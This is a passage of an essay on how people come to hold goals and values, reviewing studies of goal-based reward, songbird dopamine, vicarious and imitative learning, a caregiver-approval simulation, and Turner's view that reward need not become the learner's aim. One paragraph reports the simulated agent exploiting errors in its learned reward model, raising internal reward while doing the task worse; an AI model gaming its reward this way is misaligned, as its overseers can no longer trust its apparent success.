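Success is 1 if the player got the best result available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much success matters compared with points. It averaged 0.56 in this game. Suppose that 10 points count as 1, which puts points and success on the same scale, and that every win counts as a success. The worse 10-point picture averages 0.25 for success and 0.25 for points, so its weighted total is 0.25. The better 1-point picture averages 0.75 for success and 0.075 for points, for a weighted total of about 0.45. A player who learned from these totals would prefer the picture that earns fewer points.

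A simpler theory predicts much the same choices without involving goals. The brain might rescale every reward to the range on offer, so that 10 out of a possible 10 and 1 out of a possible 1 both count as 1. The two theories' predictions differ when there are three options. If the options pay 14, 50 and 86 points, rescaling puts the middle one halfway, at 0.5. In Molinaro and Collins's theory, only the top option is a success, so the middle one should seem much closer to the worst than to the best. With ω at 0.5 and points divided by 100, the three options are worth 0.07, 0.25 and 0.93. The researchers ran an experiment with options like these and repeated it with new people. Their model fitted better than rescaling both times.

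They did not observe the players' goals, however. The model instead assumes that everyone was trying to find the best option, which is reasonable in a game like this but would be a guess almost anywhere else. In the 800-person game, the model best described only about a third of the players, although no rival model best described more. And because points are already a familiar reward, these results don't show that a goal can create reward where there was none.

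### Learning from meaningless pictures

A stronger test uses an outcome that means nothing until someone calls it a goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, had people learn from images they had never seen before. The images substituted for rewards, and brain scans showed that they produced reward-like signals in circuits that include dopamine neurons. People who did better on a separate test of executive function, the abilities used to hold a task in mind and control attention, also learned better from goals.

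This is relevant to Millidge's account of honesty, in which the cortex must supply reward itself, not just a prediction of it. If telling someone that a picture is the goal is enough to make the reward system respond to it, then thoughts can influence what counts as a reward. But a scanner measures changes in blood flow, not dopamine, so the evidence can show which circuits respond but not the prediction errors of single neurons.

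In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) studied how well people learn this way. University students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, and saw each picture 12 times in a block. In some blocks, the right key earned a point. In the others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the right key led to the goal image. The students also had to press a separate key to collect each point or goal image, which let the researchers check that they had recognized it.

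The students learned from the goal images, but less well than from points. In the first experiment, with 54 students, accuracy was roughly 3 to 10 percentage points lower even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block. Accuracy got worse as the researchers went from one pair of images to four, although nobody needed to remember four pairs, because each trial began by showing the only pair that mattered. The students were as good at collecting goal images as at collecting points, so they knew when they had succeeded but learned less from it.

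Molinaro and Collins explain this with working memory. At first, people hold the goal in working memory and compare it with what happens, and the result serves as the reward. This lets them treat almost anything as a reward immediately, but it uses capacity they also need for learning which key goes with which picture. If the goals stay consistent, people can replace them with a simpler rule for recognizing success, which the researchers call a *compressed reward function*. The rule can move into long-term memory and work automatically, which frees working memory for the rest of the task.

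The second experiment, with 51 students, tested whether a simple rule helps people learn. The outcomes were now eight figures that differed in shape, color and whether they were full or empty. In some blocks one feature identified the goals, so that every full figure was a goal, for instance. In others the goals were, for example, a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Knowing that a figure was full and orange was then not enough, because the diamond was a goal and the circle wasn't. Students saw the goal images equally often in both kinds of block, but they were about 3 to 13 percentage points more accurate when there was a simple rule, even though nobody had told them to look for one. They also recognized goals less reliably without a simple rule, but the difference in learning remained after the researchers allowed for those mistakes.

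Four further experiments tested other explanations. Showing the images more often didn't help when there were too many to hold in mind, which suggests that they didn't gain value just by becoming familiar. People learned worse when an image was a goal on one trial and a nongoal on another, which would not be expected if they could assign value to a goal afresh each time without effort. When the images changed on every trial, people still learned, though not as well as from points. When the goal images stayed the same across blocks, learning eventually became about as efficient as learning from points. People who started with no preference between the images also came to prefer the ones that had been goals.

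The evidence for the last step of the account, in which the rule becomes automatic, is weaker. Students who collected goal images faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in the faster condition. Molinaro and Collins take the speed as a sign that recognizing success had become automatic, but acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Better learners might be faster because they expect to succeed.

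It is also possible that the goal images triggered no reward. As in Collins's account of habit and working memory, a student could have remembered that the middle key was right. The goal image would then be information, like the stranger telling Ruth she has pressed the wrong buzzer. The researchers say the part of their model that learns from reward probably includes some of this remembering. McDougle and colleagues' brain scans and the students' growing preference for the goal images both make it less likely that remembering is the whole explanation. An experiment with too many pictures to remember would be a better test, because working memory could contribute less.

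### Goals as small programs

Such a rule is like a short computer program that takes in what happened and returns a reward. For the easy figures, the program returns 1 if the figure is full and 0 if it's empty. Ruth's program might return 1 whenever she recalls a word she didn't know yesterday.

If goals work like programs, people can invent many of them by joining existing parts with connections such as "and", "before" and "without". A child who understands balls, baskets and walls can decide to throw a ball into a basket without touching the wall, then make it count only if she is standing on one leg. To make this her goal, she only has to understand the rule and adopt it. The throw can't be a conditioned reinforcer, which gets its power from being paired with something already rewarding, because no such throw has ever brought her anything good.

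A person can also follow the rule without serving the reason for having it. Molinaro and Collins mention *value capture*, in which people drift toward a simple measure and away from the richer value it stands for. Ruth wanted to talk to Owen's new neighbors, but if her rule only counts words, she may learn the names of twelve kinds of fish because they are easy to remember. The students' results suggest this would be tempting because a count is easy to check, whereas deciding whether she could now have a good conversation with a stranger takes some thought.

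### Finches that practice without a reward

Young male zebra finches provide the best evidence that an animal's own standard can drive dopamine. A young finch memorizes an adult tutor's song and later practices until his own resembles it. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out that this practice needs an internal reward function, because nothing outside the bird rewards him for getting a note right.

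In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons while finches sang. During some renditions, they played a sound that made one syllable seem distorted to the bird. Dopamine activity dropped after the distorted syllables. When the bird had come to expect a distortion and none came, activity rose at the point in the song where the distortion would have been. The birds got no food or water either way.

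In a further test, the researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another 20% of the time. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), the neurons responded more strongly to an undistorted version of the first syllable than to one of the second, as they should if they signal a prediction error. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. A clean version then gives an error of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. So the finch seems to compare his song both with the one he is aiming for and with how well he has been singing lately.

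The dopamine signal also changes how birds sing. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which researchers activated dopamine fibers in a song region of the brain whenever a bird happened to sing a syllable at a high pitch. The birds began to sing that syllable higher. When researchers disrupted dopamine in that region, the birds were worse at changing their pitch.

Turner's argument about the genome allows for this. A finch's genes can't specify his tutor's song, because the tutor might be any adult male. They only need to build a system that stores a song, and a circuit that responds when the bird's own singing comes close to it. If people had a more general system of this kind, the genes would only have to build something that stores a standard, whatever it is, and rewards Ruth for meeting it. They would not have to locate the concept of honesty in her brain.

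The finch's system is highly specialized, though. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the bird's song system, and that only those neurons signal song errors. It also reports that finches change their song to avoid a burst of noise, but come to prefer a place where they hear one. It makes little sense to ask how rewarding the noise is to the bird overall, because its value depends on whether it is part of a song or a place.

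A finch also doesn't decide what to aim for. He memorizes a song early in life and tries to copy it because he evolved to, whereas Ruth could give up Portuguese tomorrow and take up the cello. Finches are good evidence that a learned standard can produce a teaching signal, but they don't show how a person adopts a standard of her own choosing.

### What a goal makes a person notice

The students who found the simple rule could ignore color and shape, because only the difference between full and empty mattered to their goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that goals generally work this way, determining both what someone wants and which situations she treats as different. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually starts with a description of the possible situations and then adds a reward for some of them.

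In their example, you can walk to a park by any of six routes. If you only want to get there, the routes are all the same to you. If you also want coffee on the way, they fall into two groups, those that pass your favorite café and those that don't. A plan determines how likely each experience is, and Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of these sets of probabilities by how much the person prefers them. They call a group of plans that the goal ranks equally a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Two walks that each give you an 80% chance of coffee therefore count as one option, however different the scenery. They take the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we call various objects "cups" because they all serve our purpose when we want a drink, not because they share some deeper nature.

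This may be right about people, but so far it is mostly a framework. For example, Amir and colleagues predict that a learner who groups experiences by goal will do better at tasks that involve visiting several places in order and getting food only at the end. They call their predictions about the brain speculative.

They also describe a circle in the usual explanation of how people choose goals. If Ruth's goals determine what is valuable to her, she can't use that value to choose her goals. She could appeal to a higher preference about which goals to have, but that preference would need explaining too. Amir and colleagues suggest that people choose goals partly for how useful a picture of the world they give. At the start of a chess game, aiming for checkmate doesn't help because you can't see that far ahead, but aiming to control the center helps you choose your next move. This could explain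 why Ruth aims for 500 words and not for perfect fluency, but it doesn't explain why she chose Portuguese over sailors' knots, which she could learn just as easily in small steps.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that a person's values lie partly in how she divides up the possibilities. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still thinks of a day as starting at sunset. These habits affect what she does, because someone who asks "spicy or not?" may choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values part of her old life, though she feels no reward for keeping its rules.

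Aronowitz cites a study of French and German speakers as evidence that such divisions don't simply follow from what people currently find rewarding. Participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which fits the way French uses a new verb for the new movement. She knows of no study that has tested whether old values survive in the same way.

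Masha's case seems to me to show less than Aronowitz claims. Someone who grew up with miles may still think in miles after moving to France, without valuing miles. If Masha would feel no loss when the question about meat and dairy stopped occurring to her, it is hard to say she cares about the question for its own sake. But how she divides the possibilities can still affect what she comes to care about. When Owen asks about his novel, Ruth may see a choice between a true answer and a kind one, while the con man sees a choice between an answer that will please Owen and one that won't. Until he divides the possibilities as Ruth does, he can't adopt honesty as a goal in that conversation, because none of the options he is considering is the honest one.

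### Why the volunteers wanted the pictures

The volunteers in these experiments wanted an abstract picture only because a researcher had told them it was the goal. Someone who believes that all values come from innate reward can therefore argue that the goal created no new reward. On this view, the volunteers already found it rewarding to please a researcher, to get what they had come for or to be good at something, and the picture was a sign that they had succeeded.

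*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (2016) distinguishes the value a person feels from the value she calculates, which a goal inherits from the higher goals it serves. On this reading, the picture inherited its value from pleasing the researcher, just as the bus stop gets its value from Owen.

Payment is the least convincing of these explanations. The Berkeley students received course credit, which explains why they took part but not why they learned from one picture and ignored the other. A wish to please the researcher is more plausible. In Byrnes's theory, even a student alone at her computer could get Approval Reward by imagining that the researcher would be glad to see her do well.

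But this reply explains why the students adopted the goal, not how the picture came to guide their learning. When the images changed on every trial, a student had never seen the goal image together with anything good. If its value came from pleasing the researcher, the picture gained that value within a couple of seconds, because of what the student had just read. Slow learning from repeated pairings can't do this. The defender could say that the word "Goal" gave the picture its value, since students have spent years being praised for correct answers. That is quite possible, but understanding a word would still have been enough to change what served as a reward.

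The appeal to competence has a different weakness. It explains why people enjoy reaching their goals, but not why they have those goals rather than others. If evolution made it rewarding to succeed at whatever one is trying to do, that single innate reward would cover every goal anyone adopts. Learning Danish would then be exactly as rewarding as learning Portuguese, and a con man would get a reward each time he fooled someone.

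Researchers could learn more by removing the supposed source of the goal image's value. Halfway through, they could tell a student that the study is over, that she has her credit and that nobody will look at the rest of her answers, then let her keep looking for the image if she wants. If the image had only inherited its value, she should lose interest at once. If she kept looking for it, its value would have become at least partly independent of her original reason for wanting it. The students' growing preference for images that had been goals may be a sign that this can happen, although it might only be the liking people develop for anything associated with success.

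A better experiment would let people set their own goals. In all of these studies, the researcher chose the goal or assumed what it was, so the results are mostly about how people pursue goals and offer very little evidence about how they choose them. Molinaro and Collins say that research should move on to goals people set for themselves. Goals that bring no approval would be especially useful to study, such as a person's secret goal of pressing the keys in a pattern that spells her name.

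Ruth's 500 words are probably a means to something else, since we would expect them to lose most of their appeal if Owen hated Lisbon and came home. Her honesty could be different. Suppose she once resolved to tell Owen the truth. If meeting that goal is rewarding, a conversation can go badly and still count as a success, because Owen's scowl doesn't change whether she was honest. This would explain why she stays honest after a few bad conversations, without requiring her to imagine an admirer. But she could drop the resolution as easily as a language course, and after enough scowls she would have a reason to. We still need to explain why she made the resolution and why she keeps it, and other people probably played some part in both.

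## How do people take on values from others?

Ruth may have resolved to be honest because of her mother. Her mother may have hugged her whenever she admitted breaking something, until owning up began to feel good in itself. Ruth may instead have watched her brother get the hugs. Or she may have seen, without anyone being hugged, that honesty mattered to her mother and come to want it too. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) reviews the evidence for each of these kinds of learning and asks whether they can turn something neutral into an end, or only teach people new means to what they already want.

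### Working for a signal after the sugar has gone bad

When a visual cue repeatedly comes before food, it can become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that rats will press a lever to see it. But this doesn't show that they want the cue for its own sake. They may expect food to follow it, just as people go to a bus stop to catch a bus.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested whether rats want a cue for its own sake or only as a sign of food. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue without any sugar water, and they pressed it repeatedly. If they had wanted the cue only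 as a sign of sugar water, they would have had no reason to press. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

A cue linked only indirectly to food may depend even less on the food's appeal. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light signaled food and then, with no food present, that a tone signaled the light. Once the food had lost its appeal, the animals stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone. Nobody has tested whether they would also work to hear the tone. If they would, this could help explain how people come to value things several steps away from any innate reward.

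The rats' cue was an end only in a limited sense, though. They had never felt sick after seeing it, so their value estimate for the cue may have been out of date. Rigoli accepts that a stored estimate explains the result, but argues that such an estimate can become part of what an animal aims at when it makes a decision. However, conditioned reinforcers lose their effect if they keep appearing without the original reward, so Ruth's honesty would fade once her mother stopped hugging her for it.

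Yet Rigoli cites evidence that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. So either these values fade much more slowly than a rat's cue does, or something keeps rewarding them. Research on animals gives some support to the first possibility. A reaction that has died out in one cage can return in another, which suggests the animal has not completely lost what it learned. Researchers have not checked whether this also happens with conditioned reinforcers.

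Honesty is also much more abstract than a light. Rigoli suggests that people could start by valuing concrete things and then generalize. Someone might find it rewarding to attend religious services, wear traditional clothes and defer to her parents, because each has brought her approval. Her brain might then infer that she values respecting tradition, and she would start to pursue that value in new situations. Ruth could similarly have generalized from broken vases to honesty. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative, and nobody has tested it.

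### Watching someone else get the reward

Children can apparently pick up a conditioned reinforcer by watching. In 1976, S. J. Arenson had one group of children perform an action that produced a visual cue and then a reward. A second group watched other children do this, and a third saw neither the cue nor the reward. Later, children in the first two groups were more likely than those in the third to do something that produced the cue, even without a reward.

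The children who had watched may still have hoped for a reward. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the reward unattractive before the final test, as Parkinson and colleagues did with the sugar. Rigoli acknowledges in his review that nobody has done this, although *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) treats this vicarious learning as established.

The same doubt applies to a famous experiment by Albert Bandura, in which children watched a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were more likely to attack the doll themselves. They may have learned only that attacking it brings a reward.

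Rigoli and Lennon write that there is no evidence of vicarious conditioned reinforcement in other animals, though rats may come close. In *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, rats that already knew one cue meant a food pellet were given a second cue alongside it. Blocking should have kept them from learning about the second cue, but they did learn about it when a partner also got a pellet. The sound of the extra pellet falling didn't explain this, and the effect disappeared when the partner was absent. So another rat's reward can help a rat learn what a cue means, but this doesn't show that the rat would work to get the cue.

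People can also learn vicariously from stories. Rigoli and Lennon mention *Little Red Riding Hood*, which historians have used as evidence that ordinary people in medieval and early modern France valued shrewdness. A child can learn from the story without meeting a wolf. In Millidge's account, Ruth learned what honesty is from stories about children who own up to breaking a vase. If those children also ended up happy and forgiven, the stories could have made honesty attractive to her.

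### Wanting what other children get

People may take on a goal from someone else without seeing any reward. A person works out what someone else wants and begins to want it too, which Rigoli calls *imitative incentive learning*.

His best evidence comes from *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation* (Greer and Singer-Dudek, 2008), a study of six children aged three to five. The children did tasks they had already learned, and each correct answer earned them either a favorite food or a small plastic disc (for one child, a piece of string). At first, the discs did not improve the children's performance. Each child then watched peers receive discs but could not see what the peers did to earn them. After that, getting a disc for each correct answer did improve the child's performance.

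*Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tested whether children want things just because they can't have them. In the study, which involved three preschoolers, strings and toothpicks in a cup that was out of bounds to the child became rewarding when another child sat in the chair behind the cup, but not when the chair was empty.

Children can come to value objects that a peer receives, even when no adult hands them out. Three four-year-olds worked beside a peer while a chute dropped metal washers into the peer's cup. Afterward, they worked as hard for washers as for things they had liked from the start, and the washers still served as rewards in their classroom six to ten weeks later.

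Rigoli argues that the discs must have become ends, because the children never saw them come with anything else they wanted. That seems a little hasty to me. Many preschoolers have collected stickers or gold stars, and they might assume that anything children get for correct answers is worth having. The children who watched the washers fall were also doing the same kind of work as their peers and getting nothing for it, so they may have felt something like the frustration Byrnes describes in a child whose lunch has no juice. The experiments are very small, so they show that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

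Evidence from adults is weaker. In one experiment that Rigoli reviews, people who saw someone else choose a picture became more likely to choose it themselves. But the pictures paid money, so people could have treated the other person's choice as a hint about which picture paid more. In another experiment, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more eagerly, but only if they already cared about it. Under imitative incentive learning, we would expect people who had little interest in money to become interested too, but they did not.

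### Serfs, plague and the textile trade

Rigoli and Lennon use these kinds of learning to explain how whole societies keep or change their values. Their main example is a serf in medieval France. He had to give part of his harvest to a lord, who administered local justice and could punish him if he disobeyed. In their account, conditioned reinforcement made the serf value obedience for its own sake, not just as a way to avoid punishment. He also saw other serfs obeying and took on the value from them. He was probably less likely to imitate nobles, despite their status, because people believed that birth made nobles very different from serfs.

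When a society changes, its members meet new rewards and punishments, and conditioned reinforcement begins to change what some of them value. But most people still hold the old values, and because people tend to conform to the majority, imitation slows the change. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this combination helps a group adapt without losing the shared values that let its members cooperate. Imitation could also explain why a taboo survives long after it has stopped being useful.

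Rigoli and Lennon apply the idea to the start of the Industrial Revolution in England, when many textile employers resisted new machines despite the great opportunities the machines offered. They speculate that a few employers had learned from their own profits to value innovation, while most kept imitating one another's loyalty to guild traditions.

So far, this is a theory with historical illustrations. Rigoli and Lennon's list of the serf's experiences and values is hypothetical, and the history doesn't always show that people's ends changed. For instance, after the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants had more bargaining power. Some historians argue that this led them to want freedom, and Rigoli and Lennon count freedom as a newly acquired end. But the peasants may have wanted freedom all along and revolted only once they had some chance of getting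 it.

The theory also needs to predict whom people will imitate, because imitation preserves old values only when people mostly copy those who still hold them. Rigoli and Lennon point out that most Americans now describe themselves as middle class, and that they may therefore be more willing to imitate the rich than medieval serfs were. If the rich took up a new value, imitation could then spread it quickly.

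### When the teacher leaves

People can keep a value by imitating others who share it, but imitation may not explain why someone stays honest years after leaving home, when her mother is no longer there to praise her for it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval, and that this prediction then serves as a reward when the caregiver isn't there.

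They tested the idea with a program that moves around a grid of 25 squares. The grid contains a green square and three obstacles, whose positions change each episode. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. While a simulated caregiver is present, the program gets a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. If the square is five steps away, the total reward for going there is 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. Once the caregiver leaves, the total for the same trip is −0.225, so staying put is better. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore reached the green square reliably while the caregiver was there, but soon stopped going when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

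Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the program a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. The program's total reward became

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

*R*ₑ is the penalty for moving, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ is the reward that the network predicts. *P* is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 if not. If the network correctly predicts 0.4 for reaching the green square, the five-step trip is again worth 0.175 after the caregiver leaves. With the predicted reward added, the program kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

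The internal reward also helped the program learn in unfamiliar conditions. After training with one obstacle, it faced five without a caregiver. It did significantly better than a copy that could no longer learn, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think this is because a learner can recognize a good outcome more easily than it can work out how to reach it. Ruth might similarly recognize an honest answer in a situation her mother never imagined, and then work out for herself how to give it.

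In another version, the caregiver gave the reward when another player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the other player's way, and the program had to pick it up and move it. The program kept helping after the caregiver left. This is a simple example of how reward could produce concern for what happens to someone else, although the program represented nothing about the other player's welfare beyond reaching the square.

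The internal reward can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on only a twelfth of the data, it made mistakes about what the caregiver would have rewarded, and the program exploited them. Its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often, and it sometimes went in loops. A child with too little guidance might similarly become proud of merely sounding honest. Even with plenty of guidance, a learner can mistake a means for an end. If the caregiver had praised the program for moving the boulder, it could have learned to treat moving boulders as the goal.

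In this model, the internal network supplies the reward itself and not just an estimate of it, which Millidge's account of honesty needed. However, the value lasts partly because of how Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed the program. It tracks whether the caregiver is present, and the second network learns only from rewards received while the caregiver is there. If the network had counted each later episode as one in which the caregiver gave no reward, its predictions would have fallen toward zero. For Ruth's honesty to last in this way, her brain would have to treat her mother's absence differently from her mother's indifference. The simulations show that this would work, but they don't show that people's brains do it.

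### Do people imitate for approval?

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that their learner finds the caregiver's feedback rewarding. If people also imitate one another because they find approval and belonging rewarding, imitation is a form of reinforcement learning. But if people can adopt a goal just by seeing someone pursue it, reward doesn't explain where that goal came from.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives reasons why people would have learned so much from approval. Someone who learns by experience that a mushroom is poisonous may die, whereas a scolding teaches a child the same thing safely. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame his technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced farmer can disapprove of his technique during planting. Early foragers also had to carry everything they owned, so a good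 reputation may have been the most valuable thing they had.

Approval could spread norms without being innately rewarding. The paper proposes that babies learn to value approval because a caregiver's good mood tends to come with food, warmth and touch, and a bad mood with loud voices. Approval would then be a conditioned reinforcer that people come to value for its own sake, and Byrnes would not need to posit a special circuit for Approval Reward. This proposal explains how approval could have come to spread norms, but it is not direct evidence that it did.

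Praise affects children who only see others receive it. Ollendick, Dailey and Shapiro (1983), in *Vicarious reinforcement*, had pairs of children work on puzzles and praised only one child in each pair. The other children's performance also improved at first, perhaps because they were hoping for praise themselves.

Approval could also explain an effect that looks like imitation. Rigoli describes an experiment in which people chose between a small payment soon and a larger one later. They then made such choices for a partner and found out each time what the partner preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved toward the partner's. They might have taken on the partner's patience or impatience. But they may also have felt that the partner approved each time they guessed correctly, which could have reinforced choosing the same way.

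The best evidence that people imitate others even without approval comes from situations where nobody seems to be offering it. In another of Bandura's experiments, the adult who attacked the doll was neither rewarded nor punished. Children who had watched were nevertheless more likely to attack the doll later, with no obvious social reason to do so. Rigoli suggests they had inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and had come to want this too, but they might equally have discovered that hitting a doll is fun.

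Such imitation may be unusual among animals. Akins and Zentall (1998), in *Imitation in Japanese quail*, found that quail imitated another bird only if they had seen its action rewarded. This makes it less likely that children imitate only because they have seen an action rewarded, but it doesn't rule out that they imitate because they want approval. In Byrnes's theory, a child who is alone can still imagine being admired. The children who came to want discs or washers may likewise have enjoyed having what the other children had. This explanation and imitation fit equally well with the finding that a peer had to be in the chair.

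Someone might also adopt a value to win approval and later hold it for its own sake. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. She may want other people to admire her, or she may have come to like the haircut for itself, and they say researchers don't yet know when each happens. One motive could also lead to the other. Ruth might first have kept promises to please her mother, and the pleasure might then have led her to value keeping promises for its own sake. In that case, reward would explain how she acquired the value, even though she no longer keeps promises for approval.

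The two explanations make different predictions when people approve of one thing and pursue another. Suppose the con man's father praised honesty at dinner and cheated customers all day. If approval was the main influence, the boy should have grown up honest, and if imitation was, he should have learned to want what his father pursued. Real families differ in too many other ways for such cases to settle the question, but an experiment could set up a similar conflict.

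An experiment could test whether a child takes on another child's aim or learns from his approval. A friendly child would eagerly collect blue discs and ignore yellow ones, but he would look annoyed whenever the participant picked up a blue disc and smile whenever she picked up a yellow one. Later, she would work alone for discs of either color, believing that nobody would ever know which she had chosen. If she had learned from his approval, she should work harder for yellow discs. If she had taken on his aim, she should work harder for blue. Byrnes could not easily explain a preference for blue by imagined approval, because imagining the other child's reaction would strengthen a preference for yellow.

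The researchers would also have to make clear beforehand that nobody could exchange the discs for anything. Otherwise she might choose blue because she thought the other child knew something about the discs that she didn't. They could then repeat the test a few weeks later. If she still preferred blue, with no approval to gain and nothing to buy, it would be hard to explain her preference as a means to something else.

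## Do people pursue reward itself?

If the motivational claim is right and people aim at reward, Ruth would be making a mistake by refusing the drug that would trigger reward for the rest of her life but stop her from helping Owen. Her refusal makes sense if, as Alex Turner argued in 2022, reward can shape what a learner cares about without becoming one of the things it cares about.

### What a slice of pizza strengthens

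Pope and Turner's baby came to want juice rather than reward because she was thinking about juice when the reward arrived. Turner makes the same point about adults who go out for pizza after work. If you go because it would be fun to see your friends, the reward from the taste makes you more likely to go again, but it doesn't make you care more about reward itself. You would come to care more about reward if you had been thinking about how the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, and Turner accepts that some people do come to care about it. But most people care about friends and food long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. By the time they can consider triggering it directly, they already have other values to judge the idea by.

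For example, Ruth can foresee that each dose of the drug would make her more likely to take the next. She can reject the drug for Owen's sake without doubting that it works or expecting it to be unpleasant.

Turner argues that learning favors wanting whatever goes along with reward as much as it favors wanting reward itself. Turner is responding to the objection that learning favors whatever gets the most reward, so a good enough learner should end up wanting reward. Suppose a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. A robot that wanted reward would earn the same amount as one that wanted to reach the goal or one that wanted to touch red things, so training gives it no advantage.

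Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the behavior that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything. Suppose Ruth's ordinary life brings her 1 unit of reward a day. The drug would bring 100 a day, but only after 30 days of travel without reward. If the discount factor is 0.99 per day, staying at home is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and leaving is worth 0.99³⁰ × 100/(1 − 0.99), or about 7,400. If Ruth learned by such an algorithm and had tried both, she would travel for the drug. Turner points out that real learners don't explore like this, and Ruth's stored estimates can't include the value of a drug she has never taken.

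This answer works better for habits than for plans. Turner was writing mainly about model-free methods, but Ruth has a world model and could work out the 7,400 by reading about the drug. If she rated plans by their expected reward, she would start packing. Since she knows what the drug would do, she must be rating plans by something else, such as what will happen to Owen.

A person choosing between options may rate them by how rewarding it is to think about them now, as Byrnes's theory suggests. Reward would then determine what she chooses, but she wouldn't be choosing it for the sake of reward. For example, someone who rents the apartment that felt best when she walked in still wants an apartment.

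People do sometimes want the experience more than the thing. Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Byrnes similarly expects a brain like ours to have some desire to trigger its own reward, but not enough to give up everything else for it. Ruth might choose the pleasure over the pizza, yet still prefer helping Owen without enjoying it to enjoying the feeling of having helped him when she hadn't.

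### Rats and patients at the switch

Direct brain stimulation shows how strongly reward can control behavior. James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) put electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, and almost stopped when the current was off. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

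These results seem to support the motivational claim, but they also fit Turner's account. Each press triggered reward, and the reward strengthened pressing. A rat could press until it starved without any concept of reward, just as the baby in Pope and Turner's story reached for juice before she could plan.

People can tell us more about what they want. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, reported in 1972 on a young man who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat her chronic pain. At times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access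 to the device, but soon demanded it back.

If she had wanted only reward, it is hard to see why she would have begged them to take it away. A defender of the motivational claim could say that she expected more reward from family life but used the device only because its reward came sooner. She may instead have cared about her family and seen that the device was making her neglect them. Her behavior fits both explanations, so the case shows that reward can overpower a person's other aims, but not that those aims were also for reward.

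Addiction can be just as powerful, but it often depends on circumstances. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had served in Vietnam, where about a fifth of the enlisted men had become addicted to narcotics. Within three years of coming home, only about 12% of those men had become addicted again, even briefly. Heroin was harder to get in the United States, which must explain part of the low relapse rate. Still, if these men had learned from the drug to pursue reward wherever they could find it, we would expect more of them to have gone looking for heroin. Their recovery is easier to understand if reward had strengthened a habit tied to a particular place and particular people.

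### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge has argued that the reports contain little clear evidence that the patients felt intense pleasure. They certainly wanted to press again, but on his view they could have wanted this without enjoying it much.

In the rat experiments that led him to separate wanting from liking, Berridge measured pleasure by facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. When his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' striatum, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips at sugar as much as other rats did. Tiny injections of opioid drugs into certain spots in the nucleus accumbens made rats lick their lips more. So "liking" seems to depend on small opioid-sensitive regions, and "wanting" on a larger system that uses dopamine.

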